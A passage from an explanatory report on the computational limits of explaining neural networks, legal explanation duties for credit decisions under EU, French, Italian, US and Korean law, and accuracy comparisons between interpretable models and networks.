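| Find the smallest sufficient set | NP | tractable | tractable | co-NP | Σ₂ | co-NP |
| Count the cases in which the decision stays the same | tractable | tractable | #P | #P | #P | #P |
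| Check whether an input is redundant | co-NP | tractable | co-NP | co-NP | Π₂ | co-NP |
| Check whether an input is necessary | tractable | tractable | tractable | tractable | tractable | co-NP |

Two of these results contradict the usual view. For networks, the smallest sufficient set is easier to find for the whole model than for one decision. For linear models, the standard example of an interpretable model, finding this set for the whole model is as hard as it is for networks.

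The first result arises because a single decision can have many minimal sufficient reasons, meaning sets of inputs that become insufficient if any input is removed. Suppose a model approves anyone who meets at least ten of 20 conditions. If an applicant meets all 20, any ten of them are enough to guarantee approval, so there are 184,756 such sets. Bassan and colleagues prove that the whole model always has exactly one. An analyst can find it by checking whether each input can ever change the output. For a network with 1,000 inputs, this takes 1,000 hard checks, whereas explaining one decision may require testing an exponential number of sets.

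A points score shows why linear models are difficult to explain. Suppose a lender awards 15, 10 and 6 points for three conditions and 1 point for having a landline, and lends at 30 points or more. The first three conditions can add up to 0, 6, 10, 15, 16, 21, 25 or 31 points. The landline would matter only to someone with exactly 29 points from the others, which is impossible, so it never affects a decision even though it has a weight. If the threshold were 26, the landline would decide the outcome for an applicant with 25 points from the other conditions. With 50 other conditions, there would be more than a quadrillion combinations to consider.

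If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can avoid most of that work by listing only the totals that can occur. The difficulty arises when the weights have many digits. Like all the results in the table, this one concerns the worst case, and many actual models may be much easier. A proof that P = NP would remove most of these differences.

A list of sufficient inputs also explains very little. For the odd-or-even network, the list contains all 20 inputs, and it is the same for a network that gives the opposite answer every time. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) observe in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that the list for a realistic network will often include nearly every input, because an input is listed if it matters in even one unusual case.

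They therefore relax the definition so that the chosen inputs only have to determine the decision with a certain average probability, such as 95 per cent, measured on a fixed set of data. Finding a set with no superfluous input is then tractable when explaining the whole model, even a neural network, but remains NP-hard when explaining a single decision. The method starts with all the inputs and repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers the average probability least.

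This works because learning another input can never lower the average probability over all cases, although it can lower the probability in a single case. Suppose a shop checks every order with a foreign billing or delivery address, and the four combinations of domestic and foreign addresses are equally common. Before either address is known, the probability of a check is 75 per cent. If an order has a domestic billing address and a foreign delivery address, learning the billing address lowers the probability to 50 per cent, even though the shop does check the order. A method that removes inputs one by one can go wrong in such a case.

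The relaxed version gives up the guarantee for every input. If everyone over 60 in the data is retired, the method may keep retirement and drop age, even though the network uses age. There can also be exponentially many acceptable sets, so two analysts may produce different lists for the same network.

Fuller explanations are also hard to verify. According to *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025), deciding whether a set of if-then rules holds for a network is co-NP-complete, even when the rules use conditions such as "at least two of these three", as TREPAN trees do. A bank might therefore be given a correct and readable explanation of its network and be unable to confirm that it is correct. Looking for a smaller network to explain does not avoid the difficulty, because *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the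 smallest two-hidden-layer ReLU network that matches a given one is NP-hard.

### Proving one property of a whole network

A bank can also try to prove a single statement about all applicants, such as "a higher income never lowers the score". Using software to prove such statements is called formal verification. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a proof covers every input in a region, while a test covers only one. If the statement is false, the software can return a counterexample.

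The two-unit loan network is small enough to verify by hand. Its score is h₁ − 0.5h₂ − 1, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 2) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 5). Income, x₁, only enters through h₁, which counts positively, so a higher income can never lower the score. Employment, x₂, also enters through h₂, which counts negatively, so the proof that more years never lower the score takes three steps:

1. Split the applicants into those with up to five years in the job and those with more.
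2. For the first group, h₂ is always zero. More time in the job raises h₁ or leaves it at zero, so the score never falls.
3. For the second group, x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 2 is above 0.5 for any income of zero or more, so both units are on. Each further year adds 0.5 through h₁ and subtracts 0.5 through h₂, so the score stays the same.

Verification software works in much the same way. It calculates limits for each unit's value, fixes the state of units that cannot switch on or off within the region, and splits the region where necessary. Some networks need an enormous number of splits. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Checking counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a protected characteristic such as sex never changes the decision, is also co-NP-complete. Wurm adds that software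 built to check robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not alter the result, can also check both properties.

A network that does not take sex as an input passes the fairness check automatically, even if it uses proxies for sex. A network that does take sex as an input will often fail, because even a tiny effect on the score can push some borderline applicant across the threshold. Wurm makes a similar point about requiring that an output never depend on a given input. Trained networks tend to fail this requirement by margins too small to matter. The more useful requirement, that the output never depend appreciably on the input, belongs to a harder class.

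Verification works on much larger networks than one might expect from these theorems. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes rapid recent advances, although the problem remains NP-hard in general. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks with more than a few million neurons were still a challenge. A credit network with a few hundred neurons is far below that limit, but verifying a statement about all applicants brings other difficulties. Most work on verification concerns robustness close to one given input, where many units cannot switch. A statement about all applicants covers a much larger region, and checking it often requires the software to compare two copies of the network.

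Industrial verification can fall far short of a proof about the whole model. *veriFIRE* (2026) reports on the verification of a network that detects wildfires. One requirement is that the network's output change monotonically as a target in the image becomes more intense. The researchers took a collection of backgrounds and targets and checked each pair separately over a range of intensities, rather than checking all possible images. Each proof covers infinitely many images, but they all show the same target against the same background.

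Developers can avoid the check by building a network that is monotone from the start. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) states that a network is monotone if no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases. With ReLU, however, the score of such a network can't rise more slowly as an input grows, so it can't level off. The loan network's score levels off after five years of employment because of its negative weight. Designers who want a network that is monotone by construction and can also level off need a different activation function or a more elaborate design.

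Rao's theorem does not rule out proved statements of this kind, because they describe only part of what the network does. "A higher income never lowers the score" is short and true of every applicant, but many different networks satisfy it. A bank could give its supervisor ten such statements with proofs, and the supervisor could rely completely on each, but the list would omit anything that nobody had thought to ask about.

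Broader questions can help with that, but they are harder to answer. A supervisor might ask whether the network contains a backdoor, such as a combination of entries in a few fields that secures a loan whatever the rest of the application contains. The software would have to search every possible combination and, for each one, check whether every application containing it would be approved. Wurm proves that this problem is among the hardest in Σ₂ when each of those fields allows only a limited set of values. If a standard conjecture is true, no method can solve that version in general with a manageable number of ordinary robustness checks. It is still unknown whether the problem is as hard when the fields can hold any number.

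## What explanation laws ask for

Whether a bank may use a neural network for credit decisions when nobody can explain the network as a whole depends on what the law requires the bank to explain, to whom, and how accurately. Few laws on explanation mention neural networks, so lawyers must infer a network user's duties from general wording.

### The GDPR before and after a decision

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, mainly requires explanations for decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. Article 22 restricts such decisions. Where a contract or the person's consent permits them, the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it obtains their data. Article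 15 lets them ask for this information later.

Under Article 13, a bank has to inform applicants before its network scores them, so it can only describe the system in general. To that extent the duty concerns the model, but it is easy to meet. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities told organisations to find simple ways to convey the criteria behind a decision, but said the explanation need not include "disclosure of the full algorithm". A bank with a large network can therefore meet the duty by listing the kinds of data it uses, saying why they are relevant, and describing how a score leads to an offer or a refusal.

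Article 15 also applies after the decision, when the applicant wants an explanation of their own case. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the article gave applicants a right to one. The regulation mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, which is part of its preamble. A recital can guide the reading of the articles but cannot create a duty by itself. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have since settled much of the question.

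The first judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. It described its method in outline but kept the inputs and their weights secret. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision. Lölfing and Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, note that this applies where lenders rely heavily on the score. The company that runs the model then owes the explanation. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the automated decision, the woman would have had to ask the bank, which might not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

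### Why a formula is not an explanation

The second judgment, of 27 February 2025, dealt with what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, her credit score was good. The Swiss data protection law site datenrecht.ch reports that Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. An Austrian court found this too little for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

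Such a statement conveys little. For the fraud network described earlier in this report, it could fairly read "We give equal weight to your billing address and your delivery address," but a customer could not tell from that whether a foreign address makes a check more or less likely.

The Vienna court that had to enforce the ruling thought the customer should receive the mathematical formula, among other things, according to *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a note from CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law. The CJEU disagreed. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Merely sending her an algorithm is not concise or intelligible enough. datenrecht.ch reports that in the judgment the court also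 rejected a detailed description of every step in the calculation.

The ruling treats some of the most accurate explanations as inadequate. The two-unit loan network's three lines of arithmetic explain it completely for every applicant, but a bank that sent an applicant only those lines would break the law. So would a bank that used a linear model and sent only the weights. For a network with 1,000 inputs, the exact linear formula for one applicant would have 1,000 weights and would fail for the same reason.

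The CJEU suggested that it might be adequate for the company to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. For example, the bank could tell the loan applicant on €75,000 that it considered income and length of employment, and that three years in the job would have secured the loan. The bank could produce and check such a statement for a network of any size.

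A counterfactual may not always be enough. The court said only that a national judge could accept one, and the customer must still be able to understand which of her data the company used. If a network used 1,000 items of information and the counterfactual mentions two, the other 998 remain unexplained. The bank could describe them in groups, such as payment history and existing debts, but neither the court nor the GDPR specifies how broad the groups may be.

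Two other parts of the judgment are stricter on neural networks. A company must explain what it "actually applied", and a bank that takes its reasons from a surrogate may be sending applicants reasons that played no part in the decision. The company must also explain its procedure even if it is complicated, so a bank that cannot give a true and intelligible account of a refusal cannot defend itself by pointing out that it uses a neural network.

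A company also cannot withhold information simply by citing trade secrets. It must show the information it considers secret to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule wherever a trade secret was at risk, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit this. The regulator or court may therefore see more of the model than the customer does, but only to decide what she should receive.

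### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems for judging whether people are creditworthy. Three of its provisions concern explanation, each for a different audience.

Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. "Interpret" does not seem to mean following the calculation from start to finish, a standard no large network could meet. Most of the information the article requires in the instructions for use is about performance, including the system's accuracy, its known risks, and how well it works for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", which suggests that lawmakers did not mean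 to ban every system without that ability.

Annex IV lists the technical documentation that the developer must keep for the authorities. It concerns the model as a whole and covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, the training data and the test results. The developer must also document "the relevance of the different parameters". This phrase appears among the design choices, which suggests that it refers to the quantities the developers decided to take into account. A developer can describe those without knowing what the network has learned about them. But engineers also call a network's weights its parameters, so an inspector who took the phrase literally could demand an account of what each of several million weights does.

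If the documents leave the authorities in doubt, they can obtain the source code of a high-risk system, but only if they need it to assess whether the system complies and if tests and audits have proved insufficient. The Act does not require that anyone be able to understand the code.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people obtain an explanation of a decision that harms and seriously affects them, if it was based on the output of one of the high-risk systems the Act lists. The organisation that made the decision must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also applies when a human made the final decision with the system's help. A bank could meet the requirement by saying that a network scored the loan application, a loan officer followed the score, and the main reason for refusal was the applicant's short time in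 employment. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right, so many bank customers will still rely on the GDPR.

None of the high-risk duties has been tested in practice. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, so it may have little effect before those dates.

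### French limits on algorithms that revise their own rules

Public authorities have stricter duties than banks because they may act only under rules set by law. In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let authorities make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Members of parliament had objected that a self-learning algorithm might revise its own rules, so the authority would no longer know which rules it was applying.

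In decision 2018-765 DC, the council upheld the law with conditions. The authority must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, describe its main features. If it cannot describe how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not use that algorithm alone to make the decision. People must also be able to appeal to the authority, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The algorithm may not use sensitive data such as health records.

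The most important condition for neural networks is that the authority must keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that the authority can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. The council concluded that a decision may not be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

Suppose an authority used the two-unit loan network to award grants and retrained it every night. On Monday the network refuses an applicant who earns €75,000 and has been in the job for one year, when three years would have been enough. By Thursday, training has changed the constant in the first hidden unit from −2 to −2.5, and the same applicant would need four years. If the applicant asks for reasons on Thursday and nobody has kept Monday's version, the authority will explain Thursday's rules,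 which did not decide the case.

An authority can avoid this by training, testing and approving the network, then leaving it unchanged until it approves the next version. Most networks used in business already have fixed weights between updates. On this reading, the decision restricts how authorities manage their models but does not rule out neural networks.

A stricter reading is also possible, because a network has learned its rules from data even if its weights are now fixed, and an official who approves it without understanding it may not really control it. The council did not say whether good test results are enough for approval. But the explanation it requires covers only how the algorithm treated one person. French regulations specify the data used and their sources, the parameters and their weights as applied to that person's situation, and the operations carried out. For a network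 of realistic size, the hard part is making this account both detailed and intelligible.

### The Italian duty to make the algorithm knowable

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, has come closer to demanding an explanation of the model. The cases arose from a school reform in which the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts. *Algorithmic Decisions and Transparency* (2019) reports that the algorithm sent some of the highest-ranked teachers to posts far from their home provinces, in subjects and types of school they had not requested, while lower-scoring colleagues got posts near home. When teachers asked to see how this had happened, the ministry refused. According to *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures* (Iorio, 2026), it argued that there were no administrative documents to show, only source code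 protected by intellectual property law.

In 2019, the Council of State ruled that an authority may use an algorithm only if the algorithm is knowable. It reasoned that the algorithm's technical rule takes the place of a legal rule, so citizens and courts must be able to examine it as they would any other. According to Iorio, this requirement covers who developed the algorithm and how, how it reaches decisions, and which priorities the developers set when they chose and weighed the data. Sforna cites similar wording from the case law, which requires full knowledge of a rule written in a language other than legal language.

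Publishing the code does not satisfy this duty. In ruling 8472 of December 2019, the court held that an algorithm is knowable only if it is also comprehensible. Laviola (2020), in *Algoritmico, troppo algoritmico*, links this to the GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic". The court found that the ministry had not followed these principles in using its algorithm. Iorio agrees that source code does not make the legal reasoning intelligible, and argues that someone has to translate the technical rule into a legal rule that a citizen and a judge can understand.

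Taken literally, this requires an explanation of the whole model. The authority must fully explain the rule it applies to everyone, to readers who are not engineers. It could do this in one sentence for the fraud network, but not for a large network whose rule no one knows how to put into words.

But the Italian courts have not drawn that conclusion. Filodiritto's *Law and Policy of the Media in a Comparative Perspective* describes the 2019 rulings as a U-turn in favour of algorithms after more hostile earlier decisions. In February 2020 the Council of State went further and, according to Iorio, was cautiously open to machine learning even for decisions in which officials have discretion. It could hardly have been so if knowability meant that a person must be able to state everything the model has learned. Law 132 of 2025, Italy's general law on AI, also uses the term "knowability" but does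 not adopt that strict reading. It requires authorities to ensure that people can know how an AI system functions and trace how it was used, and it keeps a human responsible for the decision.

Iorio is wary of using machine learning for discretionary decisions. He finds algorithms most suitable where the law leaves the authority no choice, because an if-then program can copy the law's if-then structure. But an authority has little reason to train a network in those cases, since the legislator has already written the rule. The strict reading of the Italian duty would therefore mostly affect decisions that require judgement, where a learned model might offer something a written rule does not.

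### Banks and insurers under supervision

Financial supervisors have a stronger interest in whole models than data protection authorities do, because a faulty model can endanger a bank even if no customer complains. However, the supervisors' rules are often loosely worded.

The clearest American example was SR 11-7, a 2011 guideline on model risk. It asked banks to document each model in enough detail for people unfamiliar with it to understand how it operates, its limits and its assumptions. A strict examiner could have objected to a large neural network on this basis, because its documentation can describe how it was built and tested but not what it has learned.

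On 17 April, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced that guideline with their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* adds that it covers AI models in general but not generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The guidance would therefore cover a neural network that a large bank uses for credit decisions, but not the bank's generative AI chatbot.

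The new guidance's recommendations about understanding models cannot make a network unlawful. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the agencies, said that the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards" and that supervisors will not criticise banks for failing to follow it (Reg Report, *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). Banks must still obey the law, including laws on credit discrimination.

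Outside the United States, supervisors tend to expect more. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, examined how regulators could deal with AI models that are hard to explain. According to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, the paper found that supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain their AI models, and are unlikely to trust a model whose results nobody can understand. It also found that existing rules cover explainability only in very general terms.

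The definition of "explainability" affects how much a firm must do. *Managing explanations* defines it as the extent to which a person can receive an explanation of a model's output, which a firm could provide one output at a time. Switzerland's financial supervisor, FINMA, made explainability a key point for banks in guidance issued in December 2024. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system* describes the term as covering both why the system produced a result and how the system works, which concerns the model rather than a single output.

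Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could allow banks to use complex models with limited explainability if these perform better and the bank adds adequate safeguards. They are more cautious about models that determine regulatory capital, the money a bank must have available to absorb losses. If a network underestimated the risk of a bank's loans, the bank would have too little capital and might discover this only in a crisis. For this use, they suggest that regulators could limit complex models to certain kinds of risk or set an output floor.

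An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. If the regulator's standard formula gives a requirement of €100 million and the bank's network gives €50 million, a floor of 70 per cent means the bank must hold €70 million. The supervisor can be sure of that minimum without understanding the network. The floor limits the damage from an error in the network but does not help the supervisor detect one.

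The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires senior managers of a bank that uses its own ratings to calculate capital to have a good understanding of how the rating system is designed and how it operates. This duty covers the whole model but doesn't require complete understanding. Managers might meet this duty for a neural network if they know its inputs, purpose, weaknesses and test results, and have seen how its scores change with the main inputs, even if they can't predict its score for every borrower. A supervisor who considered this insufficient could refuse to approve the model, because a bank needs permission before it uses its own ratings to calculate capital. In practice, that gives the supervisor more power to reject an opaque network than most explanation laws do.

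The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) takes a similar approach in its August 2025 opinion on AI governance. It expects insurers to be able to explain their systems' outcomes meaningfully and to adapt the explanation to its audience. It also asks for measures proportionate to the risk, so an insurer may make up for a less explainable model with other controls, such as closer human oversight. The opinion guides supervisors in applying existing insurance law and does not ban any type of model.

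### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, a rejected applicant can obtain a statement of the specific principal reasons. These must be the reasons the lender relied on, and it is not enough to reply that the applicant failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary also does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a reason can be as short as "length of employment."

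This duty requires specific reasons for the decision but almost no information about the model. A lender whose network worked like the fraud network could give "delivery address" as a reason without saying whether a domestic or foreign address would have been better. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the applicant should be able to understand how the lender used the address.

A traditional scorecard awards separate points for each input, so the principal reasons are easy to find. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points on each input with the average for people who barely passed. Suppose those people average 40 points for income and 30 for employment, and the applicant received 35 and 10. The applicant fell short by 5 points on income and 20 on employment, so employment is the main reason.

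A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each input, so the lender has to use a method such as SHAP, whose results depend on the choice of reference applicant. This choice hardly matters when there are two inputs, since the notice can mention both, but with 1,000 inputs it can determine which four reasons the applicant sees. Regulation B permits other methods if they produce substantially similar results, but for a network there may be no agreed result to compare them with.

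In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a model's opacity is no defence. The CJEU reached much the same position in 2025. The bureau's circular only interprets the duty, which comes from the Act and Regulation B, so lenders would still have to give accurate reasons if the bureau withdrew the circular.

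Regulation B contains one test for whole models. A lender that uses age as an input in a scoring system must show that the system is based on data and statistically sound, which includes checking its predictions periodically. A neural network can pass this test even if nobody understands how the network works.

### Explanation as far as technically possible in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, deals with opacity more openly than the European or American rules. Its "high-impact" category includes systems for assessing loan applications. Businesses that provide high-impact AI must, as far as is technically feasible, prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them, and, in outline, the data used to develop it.

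That qualification removes most of the difficulty for networks, because a provider can explain the main criteria approximately and argue that nobody currently knows how to do more. It also means the duty may grow without a change in the law, since an explanation that was the best available in 2026 may no longer be enough if researchers learn how credit networks work internally. Under the CJEU's judgment, by contrast, a company owes the customer an intelligible account no matter how complex its procedure is.

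### How often a law demands an account of the whole model

An ordinary neural network is certain to fail an explanation law only if the law requires an account of the model that is correct for every input and that its reader can understand. The table compares the main rules on these points.

| Rule | What it concerns | Who receives the account | How exact it must be | Can an ordinary network comply? |
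|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The system in general | People whose data the organisation uses | Outline of the logic | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The decision | The person affected | True to what the system did, and intelligible | Usually, with a checked explanation |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Outputs and performance | The organisation using the system | Enough to interpret and use the output | Probably |
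| AI Act, Annex IV | The model | Authorities | General logic, design choices, tests | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The decision | The person affected | Main elements | Yes |
| French decision of 2018 | The decision, and control of changes to the model | The person affected | Detailed and intelligible | Only with approved versions and a good explanation of each case |
| Italian rulings of 2019 | The model | Citizens and courts | Full knowledge of the rule | Not on a strict reading |
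| EU rules on capital models | The model | Senior managers | Good understanding | Depends on the supervisor |
| US model risk guidance of 2026 | The model | Banks and supervisors | No enforceable standard | Yes |
| US credit notices | The decision | The applicant | Accurate principal reasons | Usually |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Results and main criteria | People affected | As far as technically feasible | Yes |

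Several of these rules concern the model, but only the Italian rulings can plausibly be read as requiring a full explanation of it that a lay reader can understand. The court that made those rulings has since accepted machine learning in principle. The other rules require an outline or a good understanding of the model, or documents about its design and testing. The EU's rule on algorithmic trading doesn't require an explanation of the whole model either, although some lawyers have cited it as doing so.

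Neural networks therefore do not usually break current explanation laws. They usually would if courts and supervisors gave words such as "knowable", "interpret" and "understanding" their strictest meaning, but so far courts and supervisors have mostly avoided doing so. That may change, particularly once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply and judges have to decide what "sufficiently transparent" means.

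Using a neural network creates a real risk of non-compliance when an organization must explain a single decision. A bank that gives applicants plausible reasons from a surrogate model it hasn't checked against the network may breach both the GDPR and Regulation B, which both require the actual reasons. A random forest would carry the same risk, but a small decision tree would not.

### Algorithms that courts have rejected

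Courts have ruled against opaque algorithms several times, but the best-known cases were decided on secrecy or the authority's poor reasoning rather than on the difficulty of interpreting a neural network. In one of them, Italian teachers complained that a teacher-assignment system had ignored their rankings and that the ministry would not show them why. *Automating Society Report 2020* (Chiusi, 2020) notes that the ministry has since discontinued the system.

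In another Italian case, the Supreme Court considered a private platform that used an algorithm to rate people's reputations. A lower court had accepted that the algorithm was not very transparent but left it to the market to judge whether the ratings were any good. The blog Creatori di Futuro quotes the Supreme Court's reply that the problem could not be left to the market. The platform relied on people's consent, and they could not validly consent to a calculation if they had no way of knowing how it worked.

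In February 2020, a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the court could not check the government's description of how the system worked. The court found the legislation behind SyRI too opaque to justify the intrusion into people's private lives.

Iorio also cites a 2017 case from Houston, Texas, where the school district rated teachers with a private company's statistical model and could dismiss those who scored badly. The company kept its calculations secret, and teachers could not check their scores. A federal judge allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

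In the Houston and Dutch cases, and at first in the Italian teachers' case, the people affected could not see the model at all. None of these courts had to decide what an authority owes the people affected if it discloses every weight of a network but its own experts still cannot put the rule into words.

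## Whether an interpretable model can replace the network

Bibal and colleagues think a requirement to explain the whole model would oblige a bank to replace its neural network with an interpretable model. The bank would lose little by switching if a short points score predicted repayment as well as the network. If the network predicts better, switching means more loans that fail and more refusals of people who would have repaid. The size of that loss varies greatly with the kind of data.

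### Rudin's claim about accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that an accurate model has to be hard to interpret. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns already mean something to people, such as income or number of past arrests. Once an analyst has prepared such data well, she argues, neural networks and boosted trees often predict no better than short lists of rules or logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. (Boosted trees are long series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.)

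One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, the re-arrest score, which uses more than 130 factors. The CORELS algorithm produced three rules that are about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the example doesn't show how well a neural network would have done. Rudin relies for that on other studies of re-arrest, in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate.

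She also argues that comparisons on a fixed data set miss an advantage of interpretable models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on the same data. The team gained much more by reading its models, noticing mistakes in the data and correcting them.

Rudin argues that accurate simple models might be common because the Rashomon set, the set of all models that come close to the best accuracy on a given data set, may be large. Because data are limited, many different models may come equally close. For instance, an accuracy of 74 per cent measured on 1,000 test cases is uncertain by almost 3 percentage points either way, a range that many models could fall within. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some models that a simpler one can approximate well, and so it probably includes a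 simple model too.

Rudin presents the argument as a theory, and its weak point is the word "probably". It also doesn't help anyone find the simple model. Finding the best short list of rules is computationally hard, although CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute. The argument also suggests that simple models should fail when the inputs determine the outcome almost exactly, because few models then come close to the best, and there may be no simple one among them.

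### The FICO credit challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main US credit score, invited researchers to predict whether borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and to explain their models. It released about 10,000 applications for home equity credit, with 23 inputs each. According to Rudin, the organisers expected entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards.

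*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an entry by a team that included Rudin. The team's model sorts the inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history, calculates a small points score for each group, and combines the scores in a weighted sum. The team compared it with other models ten times, each time training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest. AUC, the second measure in the table, is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

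| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model with ten groups | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Additive model without groups | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| Best boosted trees, prepared inputs | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Best ordinary network, prepared inputs | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Best ordinary network, original inputs | 69.9% | 0.764 |
| Short rule set | 71.1% | 0.621 |

"Prepared" means that the team had divided each input into ranges, such as a risk score below 64 or below 71. On this data set, the preparation improved the ordinary network by about three percentage points, far more than the gap between the network and the additive models.

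An even simpler entry used only two rules with three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that this entry reached 72 per cent accuracy, against about 74 per cent for the best model. Chen and colleagues tested the same rule-learning algorithm and obtained the AUC of 0.621 in the last row. A rule set that outputs only yes or no ranks applicants crudely, so a bank that sets interest rates by risk would lose more than the accuracy figure suggests.

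An independent test on FICO's data gave a similar result to the team's comparison, which might have favoured the team's model. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.799 for an additive model and 0.801 for the best network.

### Additive models on hundreds of other tables

Results from a single credit data set cannot settle a general claim. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that had used both kinds of model, on 430 data sets in total. They found that neither kind performed consistently better. Networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, though this advantage shrank over the years. But half of the data sets whose size was reported had seven inputs or fewer, and 70 per cent of the networks whose depth was reported had only one hidden layer.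 The review therefore provides little evidence about the best current networks.

TabArena is a harder test. It examined 1,053 data sets, kept the 51 considered realistic, and tuned each model carefully. The additive model it tested, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), has a curve for each input and can add surfaces for pairs of inputs. TabArena rated models by Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. The best network scored 1,569, the best boosted trees 1,532, the best version of EBM 1,292 and the best linear model 919. The network would be expected to beat EBM on about 83 per cent of data sets.

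Elo counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, so the size of the gap has to come from the individual data sets:

| What the model predicts | AUC of EBM | AUC of the best network |
|---|---|---|
| Default on home equity credit (FICO) | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Default on credit cards | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Whether drivers accept a coupon | 0.807 | 0.852 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 0.964 | 0.981 |

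For numerical predictions, EBM's typical error was 27 per cent larger than the best network's for Miami house prices, 45 per cent larger for a property of proteins, and 80 per cent larger for the noise of aircraft wing sections. For health insurance expenses, EBM slightly beat every network.

Much of this fits the argument about many good models. Two borrowers with identical records can fare differently because one of them later loses a job, which no model can predict from the data. By contrast, the noise a wing section makes follows from physics, and the inputs act in combination. The results for the Polish companies are a reason not to rely on this pattern. Given one company that will go bankrupt and one that won't, EBM picks the wrong one as the bankruptcy in 3.6 per cent of pairs and the best network does so in 1.9 per cent, so a lender to businesses could lose a lot of money by switching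 from the network to EBM.

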